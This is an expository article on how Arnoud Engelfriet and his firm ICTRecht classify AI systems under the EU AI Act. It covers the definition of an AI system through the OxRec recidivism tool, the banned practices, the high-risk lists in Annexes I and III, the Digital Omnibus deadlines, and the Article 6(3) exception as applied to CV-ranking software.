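# Arnoud Engelfriet on risk classification and high-risk systems under the EU AI Act

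## Engelfriet's work and the Act's overlapping categories

Arnoud Engelfriet (born 1974) is a Dutch IT lawyer and European patent attorney with a background in computer science. He is a partner and chief knowledge officer at ICTRecht, a legal services firm in Amsterdam. He runs its academy and is the principal lecturer of CAICO, a course for AI compliance officers. He has blogged about internet law since 2007. His *AI and Algorithms*, a handbook for lawyers, compliance officers and product managers, first appeared in 2024. A revised edition, co-written with Machiel Takens, followed in October 2025, and the bookseller Wristers advertises it as including "risk-classification flowcharts". Engelfriet also wrote *The Annotated AI Act*, a 450-page article-by-article commentary, according to ICTRecht's *Books* page.

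The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The Act bans some uses of AI, sets strict requirements for systems classified as high-risk, requires transparency about certain others, and leaves most of the rest alone. A company therefore has to classify its system before it can know which rules apply.

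In an interview for TechTarget's *What business leaders should know about EU AI Act compliance*, Engelfriet said that compliance and innovation "have always been somewhat at odds", but he did not expect the Act to stop AI innovation. One reason was its tiered approach, which he thought was flexible enough to let markets tailor compliance in some cases. Companies can also use a regulatory sandbox to build and test systems that are not yet in production, away from the market and end users. He expected development to be slower than before and a little safer for customers. He had also seen many people struggle with the law, some because they were still working from earlier drafts.

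The interview does not give a procedure for classifying a particular system. ICTRecht's factsheet *De AI Act* does, but it has no named author, so its reading counts as the firm's rather than as Engelfriet's own words.

### Provider, deployer and intended purpose

Engelfriet told TechTarget that "you cannot really trust a machine" and that trust goes to its designers and operators. The Act places its duties on roughly the same people. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. For a high-risk system, the provider has the heavier task, because it must take the system through a conformity assessment, a formal check against the legal requirements, and apply the CE marking. The deployer must have properly trained staff supervise the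 system in daily use and watch for incidents.

A deployer can become a provider. ICTRecht gives the example of a personnel department that sets up ChatGPT with an extensive set of prompts and data to screen CVs. This can make the department the provider of a new high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties.

The intended purpose changed in this example. This is the use that the provider specifies for a system in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. In *High-risk AI systems*, the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur calls it a decisive factor in high-risk classification. EU lawmakers confirmed its importance in the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act in July 2026. According to a recital in the European Parliament and Council's *digitale omnibus inzake AI* (2026), an AI system has a safety function only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce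 risks to health, safety or property. Identical software can therefore fall into different categories if its providers intend it for different uses.

### When software counts as an AI system

These duties apply only if the software is an AI system, which Article 3(1) of the Act defines by seven elements. The system runs on a machine, works with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and has explicit or implicit objectives. It infers from its input how to produce output such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and that output can influence a physical or virtual environment. Most of these elements exclude very little, since a lot of ordinary software runs by itself and affects something, so whether software counts as an AI system depends almost entirely on whether it infers.

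Under ICTRecht's simple test, an algorithm that only follows if-then logic written by people beforehand is outside the Act, while a system that derives its own decision rules by finding patterns in data can be an AI system.

OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool, is a good test case. The Dutch probation service has used it since 2018 to estimate the chance that a suspect or convict will reoffend, and the estimate informs advice to prosecutors and judges. *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering*, a report by the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security (Inspectie JenV), explains how the tool works. A probation officer enters thirteen characteristics, such as age, employment, income and drug misuse, and each one raises or lowers a score. For violent reoffending, being a woman lowers the score by 1.364 and drug misuse raises it by 0.4117. A formula converts the total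 into a percentage, which determines the risk category. For general reoffending, under 30% is low, 30% to 50% is medium, and anything above that is high.

In use, OxRec looks like the if-then logic that ICTRecht excludes, because it adds up fixed weights and applies cut-off points. But its developers did not choose weights such as 0.4117 themselves. They computed them from the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners, based on who had reoffended and when, using Cox proportional hazards regression, a statistical method from the 1970s for estimating patients' survival. Under ICTRecht's test, OxRec is therefore covered.

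The inspectorate went through the seven elements one at a time and reached the same result in February 2026. OxRec does not adapt after deployment, but the inspectors treated that element as optional because, under the definition, a system "may" adapt but does not have to. They considered it autonomous because people supply the inputs but do not determine the output. They found inference in its training, which they classed as supervised machine learning because the algorithm was fitted to cases with known outcomes. They also classified OxRec as high-risk. The probation service had concluded that OxRec was not an AI system, and so had done nothing to prepare for the Act.

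Inspectie JenV also found that the service had never applied OxRec correctly, because it had left out two variables and made errors in its own software. The inspectors estimated that correct use would have changed the risk category for general reoffending in just over 21% of cases. DutchNews.nl (2026) reported a temporary halt to the use of OxRec. Seena Fazel, who led the studies behind the tool, told NL Times (2026) that it was wrong to say the model "relies" on older Swedish data, because it had been revised for the Dutch population. According to the inspectors, this revision multiplied all predictions by a constant factor and left the Swedish weights unchanged. The dispute over the data's quality does not affect the classification, which depends on the numbers having come from data.

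A more serious objection is that OxRec is plain statistics. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, find the inspectorate's reasoning convincing at first sight but see grounds for caution. In a Cox regression, people decide beforehand which variables to include and how they relate to one another, and the algorithm only estimates the weights. A neural network can also learn by itself that, say, young suspects with many convictions form a separate risk group. One could reserve the word "inference" for what the neural network does, but Bijlsma and colleagues point out that the naive Bayes algorithm in many spam filters also only estimates weights within a fixed structure, and people generally call that machine learning.

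The matter remains unsettled because both readings of "infers" create problems. A broad reading makes the Act a law on statistics that covers much everyday practice in education, finance and medicine. A narrow reading excludes a score that can affect someone's liberty, even though the Act expressly lists such scores as high-risk. The Commission's guidelines on the definition lean towards the broad reading but are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

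The line is even harder to draw for three other tools. The probation service uses STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007 for male sex offenders, and an officer scores each question in whole points and adds them up. The inspectorate held that these tools are not AI systems, because people devised the arithmetic. ICTRecht's test gives the same result. But the makers of STATIC-99R chose the factors that correlated most strongly with sexual reoffending, so data shaped these rules too, through people's choices. Bijlsma and colleagues call the inspectorate's distinction unconvincing. To them, the Act's exclusion for rules made solely by people seems meant for simpler things, such as a database filter.

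ICTRecht's test has another gap. The adopted text of the Digital Omnibus on EUR-Lex adds an annex listing types of AI system for the bodies that carry out conformity assessments, including "symbolic AI, expert and knowledge-based systems". In a classic expert system, people write the knowledge and the machine reasons with it, so a system whose rules were written by hand may still fall under the Act. The test works for ordinary cases, such as telling a payroll formula from a trained CV ranker, but for scorecards and expert systems it gives a firmer answer than the law yet supports.

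### Why the pyramid is "not entirely right"

The European Commission, the EU's executive, put forward the usual picture of the Act, a pyramid with four layers. The top layer is unacceptable risk, which covers practices the Act bans, such as social scoring. The next is high risk, which includes uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Below that is limited risk, and the standard example is a chatbot that must make clear it is not a person. The broad base is minimal risk, which includes uses such as spam filters and carries no particular duties.

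According to ICTRecht, the idea behind the pyramid is that the rules get stricter the more a system touches human dignity, which it calls "not entirely right" (translated from Dutch). The Act's categories can overlap, unlike the layers of a pyramid. Bans and high-risk status depend on what someone uses the system for. The transparency duties of Article 50 depend on other factors, such as whether the system deals directly with people, and apply whether or not the system is high-risk. General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have their own rules because a model that can do almost anything has no single intended purpose to test.

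If the personnel department's CV screener from the earlier example also interviews applicants by chat and scores their answers, it is high-risk, because recruitment is one of the uses in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. Applicants must also be told that the chatbot is AI, since they might think they are talking to a recruiter. Someone who starts from the pyramid and sees the system as a chatbot will classify it as limited risk and miss nearly all of the requirements, while someone who sees it as a recruitment tool will get most of them right but may forget the disclosure.

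Others share ICTRecht's position. Gil Gasiola, in *Rebuilding the pyramid*, argues that the Commission's pyramid does not give a comprehensive classification and proposes a binary decision diagram instead. The Dutch legal scholars Meuwese and Wolswinkel called the Act more complex than a pyramid in the title of a 2024 article. The Dutch interior ministry (Ministerie van BZK) does not use the pyramid in its *AI-verordening Handreiking AI-systemen* (2025). The guide first has organisations identify their AI systems, then uses five headings for classification, two of them for general-purpose models.

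The firm is not entirely consistent in its objection. In the same factsheet it promises a classification by "risk ladder", and an unsigned ICTRecht cheat sheet numbers the risk levels, with high risk as number two. Such a ranking does little harm as a rough guide to severity. The pyramid also shows the proportions correctly, since most AI systems pose little or no risk according to the European Commission. It misleads when someone uses it to find a single category for a system and stops at the first one that fits.

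### The order of questions

A sequence of questions avoids that mistake. Put together from the factsheet's flowchart and text, ICTRecht's sequence runs as follows:

1. Is the software an AI system?
2. Does it carry out a practice that Article 5 bans?
3. Is it a product, or a safety component of a product, under one of the EU product laws in Annex I?
4. If not, does its intended purpose match a specific use in Annex III?
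5. If it does, can the provider show under Article 6(3) that it poses no significant risk of harm? (A system that profiles people cannot use this exception.)
6. Whatever came out of questions 3 to 5, do transparency duties apply, and is there a general-purpose model underneath with rules of its own?

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025) likewise asks about the Annex III category first and about significant risk afterwards. According to ICTRecht, the order spares people from having to work out for themselves which risks an application might carry and whether these are "high". That is true of questions 3 and 4, where one compares a system with a list. Question 5 brings the weighing of risk back in.

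### When the high-risk rules apply

The factsheet gives 2 August 2026 as the date for high-risk systems, but the Digital Omnibus replaced that date shortly before it arrived. Under the new Article 113, in the adopted text on EUR-Lex, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk under Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk under Annex I. Both dates are fixed, with no provision for an earlier start. The recitals, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, attribute the change to delays in the technical standards and in the national arrangements for supervision and conformity assessment.

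The postponement covers only the high-risk rules. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that the existing bans and the duties for general-purpose models continued to apply, and that the transparency duties generally took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned.

A high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. The inspectorate gave that date for OxRec, though a significant change to the tool's design after 2 December 2027 would bring the deadline forward.

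## Banned uses and the high-risk lists

Once it is clear that a piece of software is an AI system, ICTRecht asks whether it does something that Article 5 bans. The Act now bans ten practices. The full wording is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. In short, nobody may sell or use an AI system for:

- manipulating or deceiving people into decisions that are likely to cause significant harm
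- exploiting someone's age, disability or social or economic situation, again with significant harm as the likely result
- making realistic intimate or sexual images of an identifiable person without consent
- making child sexual abuse material
- social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or personality over time and then treating them badly because of the score
- predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits
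- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting faces from the internet or security cameras
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education
- inferring a person's race, political opinions, sexual orientation or similar traits from biometric data, such as facial images
- identifying people remotely and in real time in public places for law enforcement, with some exceptions

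The two bans on sexual imagery are new and start on 2 December 2026. Breaking any of the bans can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover.

### Whether the bans are absolute

ICTRecht overstates the bans when it calls them absolute, with no room for weighing interests and no point in asking the people concerned for consent.

The ban on live biometric identification has the most detailed exceptions. The police may use it where strictly necessary to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects of certain serious crimes. The country must first have passed a law that allows this. A judge or independent authority must also approve each use, normally beforehand, and may approve it only if it is necessary and proportionate. The judge or authority has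 to weigh the harm that would follow without the system against the system's effect on people's rights, and a company cannot do this weighing for itself.

The exception for emotion recognition works differently, because no authority has to weigh competing interests. The ban does not cover systems meant for medical or safety reasons. An employer who wants to measure staff morale cannot avoid the ban by citing the benefits or collecting staff signatures, so ICTRecht's description is correct here.

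Outside work and education, emotion recognition is generally permitted but high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), non-binding guidance on Article 6 that the Commission put out for consultation in May, gives the example of a call centre that uses AI to detect anger in customers' voices. That system is high-risk. If the call centre used the same software on its employees' voices, the ban would apply unless the purpose was medical or safety-related.

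Deciding whether several other bans apply requires judgement. Manipulation is banned only if it is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Social scoring can be illegal because the resulting treatment is "unjustified or disproportionate". The ban on crime prediction depends on the word "solely". This matters for tools such as OxRec, which the Dutch inspectorate classified as high-risk. ICTRecht calls the bans "absolute", which is fair once a practice meets the definition, but deciding whether it does can involve much the same weighing that the firm rules out.

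The firm's statement about consent no longer holds for every ban. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, allows a realistic intimate image if the person shown has given free, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent. Consent makes no difference to the ban on child abuse material. The exception to that ban covers activities that national law permits, such as police investigations and testing whether a system can be made to produce such material.

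EU lawmakers added these bans to fill a gap in the old list. According to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI Act’s bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*, the Commission had told a member of the European Parliament that the existing bans did not cover sexual deepfakes.

The new bans also depend less on intended purpose than most of the Act. A provider breaks them by selling a "nudification" app, or by selling a general image generator that foreseeably and repeatably produces such images without taking reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this. Which measures are reasonable depends on the system and the state of the art. A deployer breaks the bans only by using a system for the purpose of making the forbidden images. Someone who uses a poorly protected generator to draw landscapes does not break them, though its provider may have.

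### Social scoring by companies

ICTRecht's factsheet gives "social scoring by governments" (translated from Dutch) as an example of a banned practice. The Commission's 2021 proposal limited the ban to public authorities, but Article 5(1)(c) of the final Act applies to anyone. It bans social scoring that leads to people being treated badly, either in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from or out of proportion to what they did. A letting agency that turned tenants away because of a score based on their social media posts could therefore break the law.

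A private company could easily conclude from the factsheet that only governments are covered, although the factsheet does not state this. ICTRecht's cheat sheet, *AI Act*, simply lists "social scoring", which is more accurate.

### Annex I: products and their safety components

A system that Article 5 does not ban can become high-risk in two ways. The first is through Annex I, which lists EU laws on products such as toys, lifts, medical devices, cars and aircraft. Under Article 6(1), the AI system must be such a product or a safety component of one. The product law must also require an outside body to assess the product before it goes on sale.

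According to ICTRecht's text, AI within a regulated type of product is high-risk in principle, with a possible exception if the manufacturer may do the assessment itself. Under the flowchart, the AI must also be the product itself or a safety component. The European Commission gives the example of a connected toy with AI that recommends music. The toy is a regulated product, but the recommender is not high-risk because it has no safety function and cannot hurt anyone by failing.

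The exception for manufacturers who assess their own products is narrower than the factsheet suggests. Some product laws allow self-assessment only if the manufacturer has fully applied harmonised standards, which are official European technical standards. According to the draft guidelines, AI in a product self-assessed under those laws can still be high-risk, and a recital in the EU's new toy safety law says the same about toys. A toy maker who read only the factsheet might lawfully assess its own product and wrongly conclude that the AI in it was not high-risk.

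A component is a safety component if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce danger, like a vision system that stops a robot when a person comes near. It is also a safety component if its failure could endanger people or property, whatever the provider intended. The Commission illustrates this second condition with household gas appliances. AI that makes combustion more efficient is meant to save energy, but it is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion. AI that plans heating times around a family's habits is not a safety component if the worst a fault could cause is a cold house or a higher bill.

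The Digital Omnibus largely added this approach to the Act. AI used only for purposes such as convenience or performance does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

### Annex III: eight areas and the uses within them

The second way to become high-risk is through Annex III, which covers eight areas:

1. biometrics
2. critical infrastructure
3. education and vocational training
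4. employment
5. essential private and public services
6. law enforcement
7. migration, asylum and border control
8. justice and democratic processes

Each of these areas lists specific uses, and a system can be high-risk under Annex III only if its intended purpose matches one of them. ICTRecht emphasises this, and the European Commission agrees that the list of uses is exhaustive. The Commission adds that a provider cannot take a system off the list simply by having a person check its output, because human involvement does not change what the system is for. A provider also cannot avoid the list by splitting a system into harmless-looking modules, because modules that together influence a decision about someone count as one system.

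### The railway example

ICTRecht uses railways to show how specific the descriptions are. Railways are critical infrastructure, but the firm says AI for railway cybersecurity is not high-risk, because the entry on critical infrastructure covers only the physical protection of certain parts of it.

The conclusion is right as far as Annex III is concerned, but for a simpler reason. Point 2 covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It does not list railways. AI that protected a railway bridge from collapse would therefore also fall outside point 2, even though the bridge is a physical structure.

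The Act does distinguish physical safety from cybersecurity. Recital 55 excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity from the safety components of critical infrastructure. Such a component at a water company would therefore not count as a safety component under point 2, which lists water supply. The question does not arise for a railway, because point 2 does not list railways.

However, it can come up under Annex I, which includes the EU directive on the interoperability of the rail system. The European Commission gives AI that monitors a train's speed and prevents collisions as an example of a safety component. It also says that the cybersecurity exclusion in recital 55 applies only to critical infrastructure under Annex III. Under Annex I, a cybersecurity component can be a safety component if its failure could endanger people or property.

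Suppose an AI tool guards a railway signalling network and can block suspicious messages. If blocking the wrong message could endanger a train, the tool may well be a safety component. It would then be high-risk if rail law required an outside assessment of the product it belonged to. A tool that catches phishing emails at the railway's head office would not be high-risk. ICTRecht's statement is therefore too broad, although anyone who followed its flowchart in order would check Annex I first and might notice the problem.

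High-risk status would have a limited direct effect here. The rail directive is in Section B of Annex I, and most of the Act's requirements do not apply directly to products in that section. Those products' own laws are to impose similar requirements later. The Digital Omnibus also moved machinery, one of ICTRecht's main examples of a regulated product, to Section B.

### Whether the steps are unambiguous

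The manufacturer of the gas appliance has to assess risk before it can even consider the Article 6(3) exception. To know whether a fault would endanger anyone, it has to study how the system can fail and what would happen next. ICTRecht calls the classification procedure unambiguous and concludes that nobody has to work out for themselves what risks an application carries, but this example shows that the conclusion cannot be entirely right.

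An early test of the procedure also gave many unclear results. In 2023 the German organisation appliedAI classified 106 AI systems used in business functions under the draft law. It found 18% to be high-risk and 42% to be low-risk, and could not decide about the remaining 40%. One system was possibly prohibited. The share of high-risk systems could therefore have been between 18% and 58%. Many of the unclear cases involved critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement or product safety.

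These figures are out of date because lawmakers later changed the text. At the time, appliedAI had no Commission guidelines to work with, and its sample was not meant to represent all AI systems. But the study shows that people who knew the subject well could compare a system with a list and still be unable to classify it.

The draft guidelines would settle many such cases. For example, AI that screens a concert audience for an aggressive mood is high-risk because it infers emotions from faces and voices. A device that counts how often a newsreader smiles is not, because a smile is only a visible expression. A system that detects when a driver is falling asleep is not emotion recognition either, because tiredness is a physical state.

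Annex III covers AI that assesses the creditworthiness of natural persons, a term that the European Commission says includes sole traders. In one example, the Commission says that a system that scores the credit of a small business owner, whose business is not a legal entity, does not evaluate a natural person if it uses only business data. For a self-employed designer with one bank account, it is hard to say which data are business data.

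Under the draft guidelines, a system falls under point 2, on critical infrastructure, only if a member state has officially identified the organisation using it as a critical entity. That status can be confidential, so a provider may not know whether its product is high-risk. The Commission says that providers can choose to meet the high-risk requirements anyway, and that critical entities can demand this in their contracts without giving the reason. This may work in practice, but the procedure is ambiguous.

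ICTRecht's claim is most accurate for ordinary Annex III cases. A company that buys software to rank job applicants can find recruitment on the list without arguing about how dangerous ranking is.

### The case for and against fixed lists

The legal scholar Martin Ebers argues in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the Act falls short of its stated risk-based approach because it relies on lists of closed categories defined in advance. Such categories can include systems that pose little risk and miss dangerous ones.

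The draft guidelines contain examples of the high-risk list covering too much and too little. A smartwatch that tells its wearer what mood they are in is high-risk, even if nobody else sees the result. An AI companion that communicates only in text is not specifically on the list, although a lonely or distressed person may rely on it far more than on a watch. The Article 6(3) exception can help when the list covers too much, but not when it covers too little.

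Lists are still useful because a provider has to know before it sells a system whether the high-risk requirements apply, and a list gives most providers a quick answer. The European Commission also argues that the lists spare most systems in the eight areas from unnecessary burdens and lead to the same classification in every member state. If each provider assessed risk from scratch, the providers with the most to gain from a low rating would be rating their own systems.

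The European Commission can add uses to Annex III without a new law, but only within the eight existing areas and only if they pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. New areas and new bans require legislation. The Commission must review the bans and the listed uses every year. It published the first review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), in May 2026, after missing an August 2025 deadline.

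In *The Commission reviewed its AI list*, Smith (2026) reports that the review found no changes were needed yet but marked self-help therapy chatbots for monitoring. Smith, who writes about AI standards, considers the chatbots the most revealing part of the review because such chatbots have been linked to deaths in Europe and the Act's lists still do not cover them.

This conclusion is weak evidence that the lists are complete. The European Commission wrote that it could not yet make a full assessment. At the time, the high-risk rules did not apply and enforcement of the bans had not begun. The Commission consulted member states and interested parties and looked at databases of AI incidents, but it had no experience with the Annex III rules to study. Seven weeks later, Parliament and the Council adopted the two new bans, which they had been negotiating separately.

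### Systems already in use

A banned system has to be switched off, however old it is. ICTRecht says existing high-risk systems have to comply only from their first "substantial modification" after 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus has since moved that date to December 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2028 for Annex I systems.

The grace period applies to a type and model of system, not to each copy. According to the European Parliament and Council, a provider that lawfully sells the first copy before the relevant date can keep selling copies afterwards as long as the design stays the same. A provider that sold its first CV screener in November 2027 could therefore sell the same product to new customers in 2028 without meeting the high-risk requirements.

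ICTRecht also says that the Act does not formally define when a modification is substantial. As a rule of thumb, ICTRecht suggests that a change is substantial if the market would see it as a new version, such as 2.0 or 3.0, but not if the market would see it as an improvement, such as 2.3 or 3.1.

Article 3(23) does define "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. The rule for existing systems uses different words, "significant changes in their designs", but recital 177 treats the two ideas as equivalent in substance. The definition is still awkward to apply to an old system, which may never have had a conformity assessment to compare the change with.

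The firm's rule of thumb is a useful warning sign, since a major new version often involves a new design. But providers choose version numbers largely for commercial reasons. Version 3.0 may put a new interface on the same model, while version 2.4 may contain a model retrained on different data that now ranks older applicants lower. The retraining is much more likely to matter under the Act.

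## When a listed system is not high-risk

A system that matches a use in Annex III can still stay out of the high-risk class. The exception is in Article 6(3), which the European Commission's *Article 6* reproduces in full. A listed system is not high-risk if it "does not pose a significant risk of harm" to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. One way to meet this test is not to influence the outcome of decisions materially. The exception applies if the provider intends the system to do any one of four things:

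- (a) perform a narrow procedural task
- (b) improve the result of human work that is already complete
- (c) detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- (d) perform a preparatory task for an assessment relevant to a use in Annex III

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of these conditions. The exception does not apply to products and safety components that are high-risk under Annex I.

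No signed statement by Engelfriet on this exception is readily available, so the reading here is that of his firm, ICTRecht. The firm emphasizes that the provider must be able to show that its application poses no significant risk, and says the Act names four situations in which this is so. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission treats these four conditions as exhaustive and says there is no separate assessment of risk. A provider therefore cannot exempt a system that meets none of them by arguing that it is harmless, though a system that meets one can be exempt even if some risk remains. The Commission also wants the conditions read narrowly, considering whether the system materially influences decisions, and in practice most of the weighing is about that influence.

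### The four conditions in practice

ICTRecht's factsheet illustrates the exception only with a system that fails, so the examples that pass come from the draft guidelines.

Recruitment software that looks up each applicant's bar membership number in the official register performs a narrow procedural task. It reports "confirmed" or "not confirmed", and staff follow up any problems. The European Commission would also exempt a system that sorts school applications by the grade applied for, or one that flags incomplete forms so that applicants can finish them. A task that involves value judgements does not count as narrow and procedural. Software that files visa documents under headings such as "travel itinerary" qualifies, but not if it labels them "useful" or "less useful", or comments on the applicant's credibility.

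Software can meet the condition on finished human work by, for example, linking each conclusion in an official's written decision to the evidence on file. This makes the reasoning easier to trace without changing the outcome. The Commission points out that lawmakers chose the word "improve" rather than "review". Software that proposes a substantially different solution does not qualify, nor does an "improvement" that changes someone's rights or economic position. The Commission's acceptable examples include a tool that flags contradictions in finished work, although an official who sees a contradiction may well reverse the decision. The tool presumably still qualifies, because the official produced the new result.

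An audit of past hiring decisions meets the condition on decision patterns. The system in the Commission's example searches anonymised scores, interview notes and outcomes for bias or inconsistency, and takes no part in current recruitment. This condition gives software a larger role than the others, since the software's findings may lead a person to reconsider a case. However, the software may only compare decisions, not derive criteria from old ones and propose a new outcome. The person reconsidering the case must review everything that went into the original assessment.

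The Act's example of this condition, in recital 53, is a system that finds anomalies in a teacher's grading. This example is hard to reconcile with the profiling rule. The European Commission describes a system that checks recruiters' decisions against earlier patterns while evaluating the recruiters' personal characteristics, and concludes that it is high-risk because it profiles the recruiters. A report that one named teacher marks more harshly than colleagues comes close to evaluating that teacher's performance at work. A provider has a stronger case that its system is not high-risk if the system reports on decisions and is not used in staff appraisals.

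The example of a preparatory task is giving officials who handle applications for public benefits the relevant legal provisions, information on jurisdiction and any internal guidelines. This information is general, and the official still has to apply it to the applicant. If the system recommended granting or refusing the benefit in a particular case, its task would no longer be preparatory.

### The CV-sorting example

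ICTRecht's main example is a recruitment tool that sorts applications by the relevance of the CV. The tool is on the Annex III list, which expressly covers analysing and filtering job applications. To rank CVs, the software has to assess the applicants' experience, education and skills. The firm considers this profiling, so the exception is not available, even though the tool looks preparatory because a recruiter still chooses whom to hire. It adds that the rule covers acting on the basis of profiles in a broad sense, whether or not the system decides anything.

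The argument depends on whether sorting CVs counts as profiling. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law. The European Commission divides that definition into three elements: the processing is automated, it uses personal data, and its aim is to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as reliability or performance at work. A CV sorter plainly meets the first two. It probably meets the third as well, because a CV describes a person's abilities and the purpose of ranking CVs is to find out who suits the job. The Commission expressly mentions predictions about someone's ability to perform a task. A provider could object that the tool evaluates only how well a text matches a vacancy, not the person, but this objection is weak for CVs. Whether grouping people by age, sex or height is profiling depends on what the grouping is for.

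The firm merges two separate tests when it says the sorter cannot be called merely preparatory because it profiles people. Under Article 6(3), a system can perform a preparatory task and still be high-risk because of profiling, just as the system for checking recruiters could meet the condition on decision patterns and still be high-risk.

The Commission also treats most ranking tools as high-risk, but for a different reason. Its examples include a tool that produces a "top 5 candidates" list and one that scores applicants' answers in an online assessment. It classifies both as high-risk because they evaluate candidates and substantially influence the selection, and it does not mention profiling. Among its examples of high-risk recruitment systems, only the one on background checks, which produces risk scores for applicants, relies on profiling.

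If influence were the only obstacle to an exemption, a provider could argue that recruiters read every application anyway and that the order hardly affects them. That argument fails if the system profiles people. ICTRecht's reasoning is therefore stricter, and it is hard to see how a CV ranker could fall outside the GDPR's definition of profiling.

ICTRecht's cheat sheet is less reliable on this point. It omits the profiling rule and replaces the Act's condition on decision patterns with the condition that the system "does not influence the decisions" (translated from Dutch). A reader with only the cheat sheet could easily exempt the CV sorter as preparatory work.

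### Close variants

Small changes to the tool can change whether it is high-risk. It might, for example, only copy names, degrees and previous employers from CVs into a table. The European Commission exempts a similar system, which organises the information in CVs in an internal database that recruiters can search. (The Commission calls this a narrow procedural task but cites the provision on preparatory tasks. The error matters little because a task can be both.) The system may also convert degrees into standard categories if it gives them no weight.

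A tool that searches for candidates can still be high-risk. In another of the Commission's examples, a recruitment agency uses a high-risk tool that searches online platforms and the agency's own CV databases for criteria a recruiter has entered, such as years of experience, and produces a shortlist. A recruiter who searches the exempt database for "five years' experience" also gets a short list of people. The difference seems to be that the sourcing tool identifies matching candidates itself, while the database only returns what the recruiter asked for. Once the database orders its results by fit, the two are hard to tell apart.

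It is less clear whether a system that automatically rejects applicants without a confirmed licence is exempt. The system that checks the register for bar membership is exempt, but it only confirms a credential and leaves the follow-up to staff. Automatic rejection involves no value judgement, and an unlicensed applicant could not lawfully do the job anyway. But the Commission says that analysis which influences access to later stages of recruitment is in effect filtering, and it counts comparing a candidate's profile with the selection criteria as high-risk. A system can be high-risk even if it applies a fixed threshold. For example, one that tests whether pilot candidates see well enough to fly is high-risk because its results determine who is eligible. It is therefore safer to assume that a system could lose the exemption if it rejects applicants automatically. However, a tool that merely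 looks up a number under a rule that people wrote may not be an AI system at all, in which case it does not need the exemption.

A tool that ranks applicants by predicted performance is the easiest variant to classify. The definition of profiling includes performance at work among the personal aspects, and the rule is aimed at predictions about it. The tool is high-risk even if the recruiter ignores half of its predictions.

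A recruitment system that processes no personal data, and so falls outside the profiling rule, can also lose the exemption. The European Commission exempts software that uses tasks and qualifications a recruiter has already set to write a job description. If the software chooses the necessary qualifications itself, it is high-risk, because those qualifications help determine who can get the job.

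### How much of the exception survives

Most of the listed uses in recruitment, education, credit scoring and policing involve judging people, so the central function of such a system will nearly always involve profiling. That leaves the exception for the administrative work around that function. In recruitment, this work includes scheduling interviews, acknowledging applications and checking credentials. In personnel management, a system can warn a manager that a fixed-term contract is about to end and still fall under the exception, provided it does not suggest whether to renew the contract.

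This exception is modest but has practical use. The European Commission interprets the listed uses so broadly that even an interview scheduler counts as a recruitment system and needs the exception to avoid being classed as high-risk. By contrast, a tool that finds discriminatory wording in job advertisements falls outside the listed use, so its provider has no exemption to justify. The more broadly the Commission reads Annex III, the more often providers of routine office software will have to rely on Article 6(3). Wijnant (2026), in *AI Act alert*, a post for the law firm De Clercq, welcomed the clarity of the draft but warned that it may put more systems in the high-risk class.

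Combining functions narrows the exception further. An interview scheduler sold separately can be exempt, but a CV extractor that feeds a ranking module shares the ranking module's classification. The Commission also applies its rule on combined modules to AI agents that carry out linked actions. An agent that collects CVs, checks licences, ranks the applicants and invites the best five to an interview would be high-risk as a whole, even though several of its steps would be harmless alone.

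### When a person takes the final decision

Having a person make the final decision does not take a system off the Annex III list or by itself exempt it, though many providers will want to argue that their system only advises. Human oversight is one of the requirements for high-risk systems, so if it were enough for an exemption, a provider could escape the requirements by complying with one of them.

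According to the European Commission, the type and degree of human involvement may still help to show that a system meets one of the four conditions, such as that its task is procedural or preparatory, or that it only improves work a person has finished. This depends on how much of the assessment is left for the person to do. A recruiter who receives 200 applications in a neat table still has to assess all 200. If the software has marked 180 of them as a "low fit", the recruiter may only look seriously at the other 20, in which case the software has made most of the assessment even though the recruiter takes the final decision.

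The Commission's example of background checks shows that a formal review may have little effect. A caseworker is supposed to review the files, but in high-volume recruitment the employer may set aside applicants marked "high risk" before anyone opens their files.

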